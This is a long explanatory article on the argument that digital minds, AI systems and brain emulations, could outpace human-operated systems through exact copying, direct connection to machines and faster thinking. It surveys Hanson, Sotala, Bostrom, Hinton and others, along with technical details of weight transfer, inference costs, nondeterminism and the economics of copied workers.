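# Why digital minds could outpace human-operated systems: copying, direct machine connection and faster thinking

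## What is the argument that digital minds could outpace human-operated systems?

A digital mind is a cognitive system that runs as software on a computer. The term does not imply consciousness. It covers artificial intelligence (AI) systems and whole brain emulations, or uploads, which are hypothetical minds that engineers would make by scanning a particular brain and simulating it. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed the advantages that either kind might have over people. The question is whether such a mind could get results faster than a human-operated system, in which a person or organisation uses machines and a human must perceive, decide or approve before the machine acts.

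The argument that it could has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A digital mind matches a skilled human at some range of work.
2. It is possible to copy that mind exactly, to connect it directly to sensors and machines, and to run it faster on better hardware.
3. It is not possible to do any of these things to the human part of a human-operated system.
4. The digital system therefore pulls ahead wherever the number of workers, the connection between mind and machine, or the speed of thought limits the result.

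The word "wherever" restricts the conclusion a good deal. For example, if a drug trial has to follow its patients for six months, a faster mind would still have to wait six months for the results.

### Where the ability comes from

The first premise is an assumption, and most writers on the subject have treated it as one. The economist Robin Hanson described a way it could come true in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay in Extropy (1994). Programmers can move software to a new kind of computer without understanding how the software works, if they understand the language it is written in. Hanson proposed treating the brain in the same way. Researchers would learn how each small unit (a synapse, a cell, a cluster of cells) changes state in response to its neighbours, record all the units and connections of one actual brain, and run the resulting model. If the model of each unit is good enough,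 the whole should respond to inputs much as the original brain would, and so have its owner's skills. Hanson argued that such a model should exist because ordinary physics is finite and local, but granted that it might be hard to find.

AI systems meet the first premise for some tasks before others. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level across most cognitive tasks. The "range of work" in the first premise therefore differs from model to model and changes over time, and the conclusion applies only to that range. For example, a system that equals a good contract lawyer but has no other skill could outpace law firms at contracts.

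Copying, connection and speed multiply the abilities a system already has but do not create new ones. If a program cannot read an X-ray, a thousand copies of it cannot either. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the same point about speed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast through a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. He called a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a better kind. Genewein and colleagues write that running more instances of a system "would not increase an individual model's intelligence", although a large organisation of these instances might be far more capable than any member.

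Sotala suggests that extra hardware could also improve a single mind's thinking, by acting like a larger working memory and letting it weigh more considerations at once. He cites correlations between brain size and intelligence in rats, in humans and across species. This is weak support, since larger brains may also differ from smaller ones in other ways. Enlarging one mind is also different from running more copies of it.

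### Whether the human part is really fixed

The third premise is consistent with the growth of organisations, because they grow by hiring people, not by copying them. Sotala counts nine months of gestation and then two to three decades before a person does productive work. He also notes that adding people increases an organisation's parallel speed but not its serial speed. Ten analysts can read ten reports at once, but none of them reads any faster. By contrast, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected that training a very intelligent machine would be expensive but training the next one would cost very little, because the information in memory can pass rapidly from one machine to another.

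The premise describes people with the brains and bodies they have now, so it could also stop being true. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, imagined electronics that connect directly to the sensory and motor nerves and later replace the brain piece by piece as it fails. Someone partway through that process would have some of a digital mind's direct connections to machines, and by the end would be a digital mind.

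### Terms

A mind can be copied or moved to a faster machine only if it is separable from its substrate, the physical hardware that carries out its computation, such as neurons or chips. Genewein and colleagues write that an AI system is separable because it has a complete description in code, so any sufficiently powerful digital computer can run it, slow it down or halt it.

Most current AI systems are neural networks. Training gives a network its weights, the stored numbers that hold what it has learned. A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. As it works on a task, it builds up a context state, the temporary memory of one running session. Each running copy of a model is called an instance. A thousand instances can have identical weights but different context states, and an operator can save and copy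 a context state separately from the weights. Genewein and colleagues compare a system's source code to DNA and its memory state to lifetime experience. Identical twins share DNA but not lifetime experience, whereas a copied digital mind can start with both the original's code and its memory, so it can begin partway through the original's task.

Serial speed is how fast a mind can complete steps that depend on one another, such as the lines of a proof. Parallel capacity is how much independent work it can do at the same time, such as writing several unrelated letters. In an example of Sotala's, a mind with twice the serial power of a human brain might experience two seconds for every second on the clock, and even a 10 per cent advantage would give it more than an extra month each year. The speed-up factor is how many times faster a mind runs than some baseline. The baseline has to be stated,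 because ten times faster than a person reads is a different claim from ten times faster than last year's model.

Connections can be measured by bandwidth, the amount of information they carry per second, and latency, the delay between a signal and the response to it. A lorry full of hard drives has enormous bandwidth but a latency of hours. Genewein and colleagues are describing bandwidth when they remark that present language models can take in several books in seconds. Whether a machine can brake a car in time depends much more on latency.

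### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

A bank could use different degrees of automation to decide which card payments to block. An unaided person would read payment slips and judge each one from memory. A person with tools searches a database and has a program calculate a risk score, but still looks at every payment and decides. A person supervising automation approves or rejects the program's recommendations. This arrangement, in which a person must approve an action before it happens, is called a human in the loop. In an autonomous system, the program blocks the payment, and staff may read about it afterwards.

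Human-operated systems include both a person using tools and a program whose work a supervisor must approve. Suppose a bank's program takes one second to process a payment and a supervisor takes 29 seconds to approve it. Doubling the program's speed cuts the total only from 30 seconds to 29.5, but it halves the time for a system that needs no approval, from one second to half a second. Hiring more supervisors would let the bank handle more payments per hour, but approving each one would still take 29 seconds.

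Being autonomous is different from being a digital mind. A thermostat is autonomous but is not a digital mind, while a language model that drafts letters for a clerk to approve is a digital mind inside a human-operated system. The software in that system can be copied and sped up as freely as in any other, but this does not copy or speed up the clerk.

Outperforming an unaided person proves little, since a pocket calculator can do it. Comparing a digital mind with people who have tools is also difficult because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, technology and education keep raising what people can do. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it. The report therefore defines superintelligence against a fixed standard. At minimum, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts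 who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. This definition leaves open whether a digital mind would outpace an organisation with the tools of its own day. That test is harder in that the tools are better, but easier in that most organisations are much smaller.

### How the idea developed

Solomonoff's 1985 essay covered copying, direct connection and machine speed. He expected that trained memory could be transferred cheaply and that machines would process optical, radar, sound, radio and telephone signals very rapidly. He also wrote that human scientists communicate through narrow verbal channels, while the parts of one large machine would have fast access to each other.

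He then modelled what might happen once machines could do computer science. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

In the first equation, the same spending buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, researchers make computing cheaper. Solomonoff chose the constant *A* so that a community of unchanging size would double *x* every four years. Together, the equations make *c* infinite in a finite time. This takes about 11 years when *R* is 0.1, meaning that each year's spending would add a tenth of the original community at starting prices. Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations break down near that point, but he thought growth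 of at least a hundredfold was very likely over the period. Sotala cites the essay for the "speed explosion", in which fast-running digital researchers design still faster computers for themselves. But *c* measures the size of a community, so the growth in Solomonoff's equations can come entirely from more researchers and cheaper hardware, without any individual mind thinking faster.

Moravec wrote that a mind on very fast hardware might experience a year of thinking time in one second of real time, a speed-up factor of about 32 million. His essay does not calculate what hardware this would require. He also wrote that a human mind moved into a computer would connect to data less directly than an AI system, because it would have a simulated body and would need to translate every piece of data into something it could see or handle. It would have to shed much of its human interface to work on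 data directly, as AI systems do.

Hanson's Extropy essay made copying central to the argument. A copy of an upload needs no upbringing or professional training and can start work at once, and Hanson concluded that this would have large effects on wages and population. He was cautious about speed, because much faster uploads might not repay the cost of their hardware while most co-workers and physical processes still ran at human pace.

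*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2016), a philosophical analysis that first appeared in 2010, distinguishes the speed explosion from the intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent successor. The argument that digital minds could outpace people requires neither, because a mind of fixed ability, running at a fixed multiple of human speed in a fixed number of copies, would be enough.

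Sotala's survey covers digital minds' advantages in hardware, self-improvement and co-operation, and the handicaps of human reasoning. He says the hardware advantages depend on hardware continuing to improve, copying requires enough machines to run the copies, and nearly everything else requires minds that are easy to modify. In a commentary on the survey for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher used the name "Decisive Advantage Thesis" for the claim that future AI systems would have decisive advantages over people. He found the case for it reasonably strong, but not enough by itself to establish an intelligence explosion or a catastrophe, because one would also have to show that the advantages are of the right kind.

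In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues published a report, since revised, that listed six advantages, all of which grow with computing power. They write that people also gain from faster computers, but AI systems gain disproportionately.

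| List | Copying | Direct connection | Faster thinking | Outside the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala, 2012 | Copyability; perfect co-operation; transfer of skills | Superior communication | Superior serial power | Parallel power and memory; better algorithms; new mental modules; modifiable motivation; freedom from human biases |
| Bostrom, 2014, from AI Impacts | Duplicability; goal coordination; memory sharing | Additional sensors | Speed of computational elements; internal communication speed | Number of computational elements; storage capacity; reliability and lifespan; editability; new modules, modalities and algorithms |
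| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Lossless replication; high-bandwidth sharing of experience | Input and output speed | Internal processing speed; substrate independence | Working memory and memorisation |

Some of these placings are debatable. Substrate independence, for example, makes copying possible as much as speed. Direct connection is the least developed of the three advantages in these sources. Bostrom spends a single sentence on extra sensors, and Sotala's "superior communication" is mostly about minds talking to other minds, so neither gives much support to a claim about minds wired to machines. The last column lists items that might raise ability itself, such as editing a mind or giving it new modules. These matter a great deal to forecasts of superintelligence, but the argument about outpacing people does not depend on them.

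Some differences on these lists do not always favour the machine. Bostrom notes that sharing memories requires a common format, so first-generation brain emulations could not simply swap what they know. Genewein and colleagues add that analogue computation might in principle use less energy, and that a digital mind must convert signals between analogue and digital form to deal with the physical world. They also report Neil Lawrence's argument that limited communication is partly an asset for humans, because people can pass so little information to one another that they have to build deep models of the world and of each other, which a mind with high bandwidth may never need to do. Training on human data seems to give current models some grasp of human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that is enough.

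## How is a digital mind copied without loss, and what does a copy cost?

A computer stores a digital mind as bits, each either 0 or 1. A memory chip might represent 0 with a low voltage and 1 with a high one, and read anything below the halfway point as 0. If noise shifts the voltage slightly during copying, the receiving chip still reads the right bit and writes it at the standard voltage, so the noise does not reach the copy.

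The hundredth digital copy in a series, each made from the one before, can be identical to the original, but analogue copies accumulate errors. When someone copies a cassette tape, the new tape has the music, the old tape's hiss and some hiss of its own. If each copy adds an independent random error with a typical size of 1 per cent, the typical error after *n* copies in a row is √*n* per cent, which reaches 10 per cent after 100 copies.

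Noise is occasionally strong enough to flip a bit. Error-correcting codes repair these errors by storing extra bits. In the simplest code, the computer stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each stored bit has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the vote fails only when at least two of the three are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. Practical codes do better with fewer extra bits.

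A checksum, a short number that a program calculates from a whole file, catches errors that remain. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and if the two numbers differ, it fetches the file or the damaged part again. With a good 256-bit checksum, the chance of missing a random error is about 1 in 10<sup>77</sup>, so an operator can reasonably treat the copy as exact.

### What has to be copied

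A copy of the weights reproduces most of a network's skills but is not enough to continue a particular job. Suppose a model has spent a day on a client's tax case. Its weights have not changed, and everything it has found out about the case is in its context state and any notes it saved to disk. It also depends on surrounding software, such as its standing instructions, its access to the client's records and the programs that let it use a calculator or send an email. A copy of the weights alone would be just as good at tax law but would have no information about the client and no way to open the files.

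An operator who loses the context state can rebuild it if the text of the session survives. A language model creates this state by processing all the text it has been given, before it writes new tokens one at a time. Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025) timed this in *fabric-lib* for a model with 235 billion parameters (individual weights). With 128,000 tokens of text, the model took 16.7 seconds to produce its first new token. When one group of machines processed the text and sent the context state to another group, which wrote the answer, the first token took 17.1 seconds. Most of the extra time came from an additional calculation, not from moving the state.

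A context state is small compared with the weights. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts it at about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens in a one-trillion-parameter model, whose weights take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. Operators therefore often keep the state to avoid processing the same text twice.

Even the files that belong with the weights can be easy to overlook. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model on the results of its own attempts at tasks, and in many set-ups one group of machines updates the weights while another runs the model. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes such a system, which sends 260 gigabytes of new weights after every training step. The model also uses a lookup table of about 100 gigabytes. The system never sends this table because each receiving machine already has it, but a new machine would need both the table and the weights.

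### How long a copy takes

Mistral, a French AI company, released the weights of its model Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 and says it has one trillion parameters. With 5 per cent allowed for rounding, a copy with one byte per parameter takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A connection of 100 gigabits per second would transfer it in 84 seconds, and one of 10 gigabits per second would take 14 minutes.

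Training the model took much longer. Mistral used 4,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI systems, for roughly two months, which is equivalent to running one GPU for more than 650 years (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Mistral had to pay for this training only once, however many copies anyone makes.

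Each new human worker has to be raised and trained separately, which takes two or three decades. Sotala adds the cost of raising a child in the United States, which he put at $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years. Twenty years is about 7.5 million times as long as 84 seconds. This comparison is fair for the world's total supply of skilled workers, but not for a single firm, which can hire someone already trained and may wait only weeks or months for one more accountant. If every firm wants more accountants at the same time, hiring only moves the shortage from one firm to another.

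Transfers inside a data centre can be faster than the Mistral example. Licker and colleagues sent the weights of a trillion-parameter model from 256 GPUs to 128 others in about 1.2 seconds, while earlier systems took 10 to 100 seconds for models of similar size. The earlier systems collected the weights on one machine and sent them from there, so that machine's network connection limited the speed. In the new system, every sending GPU writes directly to the receiving GPUs, which uses all their connections at once.

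At these speeds, preparing and loading the weights takes longer than sending them. In *FlashNext-RL*, sending the data to a receiving machine takes about 0.7 seconds, but the whole update takes 15 to 18 seconds because the software also has to gather the weights, convert them to another format and load them. Both systems send weights to machines that are already running and set up for the model, so these times leave out the setup that an empty data centre would need.

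### Why running a copy costs more than making one

A terabyte fits on an ordinary hard drive, so anyone with a copy of the weights can store more copies cheaply. A stored copy does no work, though. The number of instances that can run at the same time is

*N* = *C* / *c*

where *C* is the available computing power and *c* is the amount that each instance needs. Making another copy of the file changes neither.

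Epoch AI, a research group, estimated *C* for the two newest types of Nvidia chip. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's supply of AI computing power. The estimate assumes that all of them run Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, and that each user receives at least 35 tokens per second. Dividing the chips' total output in tokens per second by 35 gives the largest number of sessions that could run at once.

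| Text to process for every 1,000 tokens written | Total output, tokens per second | Sessions at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | about 14 million |

The same chips can run about 40 times as many short sessions as long ones. An AI system working on a large project for days must keep track of a lot of text, so the bottom row is probably the better guide to how many digital workers these chips could support. The chips are also already in use. Epoch AI's rough estimates of existing demand range from 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. Demand appears to be growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grows 3.4-fold.

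These sessions do not each need their own copy of the weights. In an idealised version of Epoch AI's calculation, a rack of 72 chips loads the weights once and reaches its maximum output when running about 870 short sessions at once. Each session still counts as a separate instance, so starting another instance on a machine that already runs the model may involve no copying of weights.

The chips that train a model can also run it. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of the older of the two chip types produces about 400,000 tokens per second on short sessions. Mistral's 4,000 chips would fill about 56 such racks and could run roughly 630,000 sessions at once, if Mistral Large 4 needs as much computing per token as Kimi K2.6. A company that finishes training a model can therefore put a very large number of instances to work immediately, but only if it stops using the chips for training.

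Mistral's prices give a rough estimate of *c* in dollars. It charges $2.10 per million tokens that Mistral Large 4 writes and $0.70 per million that it processes. An instance that wrote 35 tokens per second all year, and processed 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it wrote, would cost about $8,500. If it processed 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it wrote, it would cost about $101,000, which is more than many salaries. Mistral charges only a tenth as much to process text whose context state it has saved. If that discount applied to all the processed text, the $101,000 would fall to about $12,000. Mistral's own costs may be higher or lower than these prices.

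Genewein and colleagues expect *N* to rise quickly. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplied together and rounded down, these rates give a tenfold increase each year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run ten billion instances for every one they can run today, more than the number of people alive. Even if spending stopped growing, the cost of running a given workload would fall about fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

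Those figures apply only if the model stays the same. Genewein and colleagues point out that better models may each need much more computing power, and that developers may use much of the new hardware for research instead of running instances. The three exponential trends also may not continue for a decade, and small changes in the annual rate make a large difference. At fivefold growth a year, the increase over the decade would be about ten-millionfold, a thousandth of the estimate.

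### Do identical copies behave identically?

Operators often compress weights to save memory. Lossless compression, like a zip file, gives back exactly the original numbers. *Quantisation* loses information because it rounds each weight to a coarser scale. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so many different weights become the same and nobody can recover the originals from the compressed file. The 1.2-second transfer by Licker and colleagues included rounding from 16 bits to 8, so the receiving machines received an approximation of the trained model.

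Rounding the weights changes the results of later calculations and can change what the model writes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open-weight models have performed differently when different companies ran them. Quantisation is one likely reason, but the companies may also have used different serving software or prompt formats, so these differences do not show how much quantisation alone contributes. A company that sells a compressed model should test that version, since results for the original may not apply to it.

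Copies with exactly the same weights can also give different answers to the same question. Some of this variation is deliberate, because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and the software usually picks one of the likely tokens at random. The picks should be the same if the operator starts the random number generator from the same number each time, but in practice they often differ. This can happen even when the software always takes the most likely token.

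The remaining variation comes from rounding during the calculation. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He on *Connectionism*, the blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order of the additions changes. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and chips divide up their additions differently for batches of different sizes. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Horace He identifies the changing load on the server as the main cause, so an answer can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment.

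Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *LLM-42*, using a model with eight billion parameters. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again in changing batches, and compared the 512-token answers. The two versions of each answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched throughout. The rest had almost nothing in common after the first difference, because a language model bases each token on the ones before it.

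Making the chips add in the same order every time removes this variation but slows them down. In tests by the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, 50 trials of the same prompt gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode but always just one in deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic mode took about 34 per cent longer on average, compared with 61.5 per cent for Thinking Machines' own version. The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. Gond and colleagues found that when one request out of 11 needed deterministic output, the whole batch slowed from 931 tokens per second to 415.

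Researchers have since looked for methods with less overhead. Gond and colleagues' system generates tokens at full speed, rechecks them in a fixed order and goes back if it finds a mismatch. In their tests, it never had to go back for more than half of the requests. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls batch sizes so that the chips can keep using their faster methods. According to *Vosti* (2026), consistent arithmetic is not enough, because the software that schedules requests and stores context states must also supply the same inputs each time.

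This variation is not a defect in copying, because a single model on a single machine also gives different answers on different occasions. Two copies' answers need not differ from each other any more than one copy's answers differ from run to run. The variation matters little to the argument that digital minds could outpace people, which requires copies to be equally skilled, not to use the same words. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants to repeat a session exactly to find out why a model made a mistake.

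### Mortal computation and its lower energy use

Exact copying is possible because of how engineers build computers, and they could build them differently. In the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton says that digital computers need precisely made chips and a lot of energy, but this design lets the same model run on any of them. He calls such a model immortal because if one machine breaks, the operator can load the model's weights onto another.

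The alternative is *mortal computation*, in which a network learns to use the particular electrical properties of one piece of analogue hardware. Manufacturing always leaves small differences between devices. A digital chip hides these differences by treating every voltage as 0 or 1, whereas an analogue network learns to work around them. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that this makes the network specific to its own device. Its settings would not work properly on a second device with different imperfections, and its knowledge is lost when the hardware fails.

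Training a new device to imitate the old one's outputs can still pass on the knowledge. Hinton compares this to education and calls it slow and painful. It also gives only an approximate copy, since the new device learns from a limited set of examples. Digital models can avoid this, and Hinton adds that many identical copies can share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights.

Mortal computation is attractive because it could use much less energy. *Mortal Computation* (2023) attributes part of the saving to moving less data. An ordinary computer keeps weights in one place and does arithmetic in another, so it uses energy to move numbers back and forth. In Epoch AI's example, a rack has to read up to 500 gigabytes of weights from memory every time it produces the next token for its batch of users. Analogue hardware could store a weight in the same component that does the calculation.

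Choosing analogue hardware for its efficiency would mean giving up fast and exact copying. Designers have a strong reason to stay with digital hardware for now, because Hinton writes that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks on digital computers, scales much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware. If that changed and energy became the main limit on AI, some future AI systems might be as hard to copy as people are, and the argument from copying would not apply to them.

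### Copying an emulated brain

Human brains are mortal in Hinton's sense because what a person knows is stored in one particular set of neurons. To copy a brain, someone would first have to digitize its contents. *Digital People FAQ*, from the blog Cold Takes, divides the task into four steps: observing the important details of what the brain does, writing software that simulates them, running the software, and providing a good enough virtual body and environment. The author guesses that the first step is the hard one and writes that neuroscientists seem nowhere near ready to attempt it.

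The first scan could lose information because it would measure a physical brain. Once a working emulation existed, an operator could copy it like any other software, without further loss. If the scanner missed some property of synapses that affects memory, every copy would have the same gap. Checksums would not reveal it, because they can only check a copy against the scanned file, not against the brain.

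Running many emulations could still be expensive. Sotala cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that an emulation would need between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations per second to run at the speed of a living brain. The Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's estimate can together perform at most about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second. That is enough to run about 42,000 emulations at the low end of the range, but only one at the high end, at about 1/240 of normal speed. These figures could be too high, because the chips' maximum assumes four-bit arithmetic and an emulation might need more precise numbers, which the chips process more slowly.

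## What can many copies do that one mind or a human organisation cannot?

A thousand copies of a digital tax adviser can serve a thousand clients, as can a firm with a thousand human advisers. The copies have two advantages over the firm. They can combine what each of them learns, and an operator can organise them in ways that people would refuse or could not manage.

### Learning from data that other copies saw

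Developers train a large neural network by running many copies of it on different data at the same time. All *K* copies start with the same weights, *w*. Each copy processes its own share of the data and calculates Δ, the change in the weights that would improve its performance on that share. The machines exchange these changes, and every copy applies the average:

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* + (Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub> + … + Δ<sub>*K*</sub>) / *K*

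Suppose two copies of a tiny model start with the same two weights, 0.50 and −0.20. The first copy reads legal documents and calculates that the first weight should rise by 0.04. The second reads medical papers and calculates that the second weight should fall by 0.06. The copies average their changes, which gives +0.02 for the first weight and −0.03 for the second, so both end up with 0.52 and −0.23. The first copy has now learned from medical papers it never read, although averaging halves each change. In a real network, most documents affect many of the same weights, so some changes cancel out.

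Averaging the changes from *K* copies also reduces noise. If each copy's change contains an independent random error, the error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, so 100 copies reduce it tenfold. More accurate changes let developers take larger steps, but only up to a point, after which extra copies add little to each update.

Hinton described the effect of this sharing at a 2023 conference: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it", as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He has also said in talks that copies of a large model exchange about a trillion bits at a time, while a spoken sentence carries about a hundred. Both figures are reasonable. Describing a change to every parameter in a trillion-parameter model takes at least a trillion bits. A 20-word sentence has about 100 letters, and each carries about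 one bit because English is predictable.

However, this comparison counts the bits that copies send, which can far exceed the new information the other copies receive. Suppose one copy reads a sentence containing 100 bits of information and uses it to calculate a change to a trillion weights. The other copies have the same weights and learning program, so they could have calculated the same change from the sentence. Receiving the changes to all trillion weights therefore gives them at most 100 bits of new information.

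Exchanging updates mainly saves each copy the work of processing all the data itself. If 1,000 copies each read a different book, every copy can receive an update based on all 1,000 books in little more than the time it takes to read one. A human student would have to read them all. This advantage is large, but closer to a thousandfold than to the ten-billionfold difference in Hinton's figures.

Averaging also works only if the copies have the same or nearly the same weights. Two networks trained separately might both recognise cats and dogs, but one might detect cats with a unit that the other uses for dogs. Averaging their weights could produce units that detect neither. Analogue devices that use mortal computation have a similar problem.

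Most models also keep the same weights after a company deploys them. If one instance discovers that the tax office has changed a form, the others do not learn this unless that instance leaves a note where they can read it or the developers include it in later training. Hinton's "whenever" therefore describes training better than ordinary use. The system in *FlashNext-RL* comes close to what he describes, because every running instance receives new weights after each training step.

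### Exchanging context states

Instances usually communicate in text, which they write one token at a time. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) tried connecting models directly. Two models process the same question, and a small additional network converts the first model's context state into a form the second can use and adds it to the second model's own state. They trained only this network and left both models unchanged.

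In one test, both models had about half a billion parameters. The second model averaged 37 per cent on four sets of multiple-choice questions by itself. It averaged 43 per cent when the first model sent it a written analysis and 48 per cent with the direct connection. On one of the four sets, the direct connection cut the average time per question from 1.52 seconds to 0.40, because the first model did not have to write an analysis of about 80 tokens. Across the paper's main tests, the direct connection was about 2.5 times as fast as text.

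The evidence on speed is stronger than the evidence on accuracy. When Fu and colleagues connected the second model to a copy of itself, which had no extra knowledge, its accuracy still averaged 46 per cent. Most of the improvement over working alone therefore did not depend on a different partner, and may have come from training the connecting network. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and each pair needed its own connecting network.

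Copies of the same model can use each other's context state without a converter. An operator can have one instance read a 1,000-page case file, then copy its context state to get 20 instances that have read it. Twenty lawyers would each have to read the file themselves. But if the 20 instances then interview different witnesses, their context states will differ, and there is no established way to merge them, so the instances would have to write reports for each other, as the lawyers would.

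### Copied workers and falling wages

In an essay in Extropy, Hanson illustrates how copying could change the organisation of work with an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have none of her possessions and would need to earn its own living. She might agree if the copy's wages would make its life worth living. If wages were well above that minimum, the copy could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

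Each copy competes with existing lawyers and pushes wages down. Copying continues until wages reach the lowest amount any capable upload will accept. Most uploads might refuse to copy themselves on these terms, but a few willing ones could supply the whole market. Many lawyers would lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers had risen, and a large share of those still working would be copies of one person.

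Wages cannot stay below the cost of running a copy. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) adds that copying would raise demand for computers, so hardware costs would rise and wages would fall until the two were equal. If a contract lawyer earns $150,000 a year and the hardware for one copy costs $12,000, the final wage could be anywhere between these figures, depending on how quickly manufacturers can build more computers. The argument has fewer steps for AI systems, because the owner decides how many instances to run and does not have to find a worker who agrees to be copied.

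Hanson expected early uploads to be at a disadvantage in jobs that need a human body, and he thought a large family of copies might think too much alike for creative work. New workers would also need time to learn each job from their colleagues. Copies would be better suited to contract law, because a client who trusts one of them has reason to trust them all. Hanson also thought total wealth would rise, so people who owned shares in the new businesses could become richer even as their wages fell.

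This argument is about cost rather than speed, but lower costs could still help digital minds outpace people, because an organisation that pays only for hardware can afford to put many more workers on a job.

### Superorganisms

Shulman argued that competition would favour emulations that accept deletion. He used the term superorganism for a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save the state of an emulation when it was rested and focused, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. No copy would work long enough to become tired or bored. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

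A superorganism could also experiment with education by teaching thousands or millions of copies using different methods, deleting all but the best performers and starting the next round from those. A school cannot teach the same pupil mathematics in a thousand ways and keep only the best result.

An emulation might accept deletion because it would lose only the memories formed since the last copy was made, while other copies continued its projects. Shulman compares this to waking up with no memory of the night before. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that the survey did not cover copies that exist side by side. Other emulations might value their own survival but accept deletion out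 of loyalty, as some soldiers accept death. The argument does not require most people to agree, since a few willing people could supply all the copies.

Regular deletion would also keep the members' values the same. Copies with different experiences might gradually come to want different things, but the group could replace each one with a fresh copy before that happened.

Hanson replied to Shulman in his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs* that a group that allows only short-lived copies of a single mind may innovate much less. A fresh copy lacks the skills its predecessor learned on the job. If the copies instead keep adapting to different jobs, they may be hard to merge, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. For neural networks, averaging the copies' weights partly solves the merging problem, but only while those weights remain similar.

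Hanson also argued that minds with identical values can still co-ordinate badly, and that contracts and property rights would provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. For instance, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson accepted that copies of one highly trained worker would co-operate somewhat more easily, but saw no reason for this to produce much larger groups. In human history, teams and firms have achieved more loyalty than nations.

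Identical values can even cause conflict. If a lawyer wants to keep her job and her husband, an exact copy of her will want them too. Hanson's lawyer avoids this problem because the copy agrees to start again and let her keep both. In the 1994 essay, Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. He also thought that an upload with a million copies might try especially hard to be different from its copies.

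Language models resemble Shulman's short-lived workers in one respect, since each new session normally starts from the same weights and ends when the job is done. But instructions can give two instances of the same model opposing goals from the start. For example, one might negotiate a house sale for the buyer and the other for the seller.

### The automated firm

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel applied the argument to companies in an essay that he later turned into an animated film, *What will automated firms look like?* He thinks people underestimate what AI systems could do as a group when they imagine everyone having one very clever assistant. He writes that the systems' collective advantages "have nothing to do with raw IQ" and come from their being digital (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh*, 2025). In the firm he describes, every worker and manager is an AI system.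 Copies of the chief executive could review every product plan, answer every customer and handle every negotiation, so one manager's judgement would reach every part of the business.

Human managers do not have enough time to follow the work of thousands of employees. If the head of a company with 10,000 employees spent 2,000 hours a year talking to staff one at a time, each employee would get 12 minutes a year. A digital manager with 10,000 copies could have one copy follow each employee's work all year.

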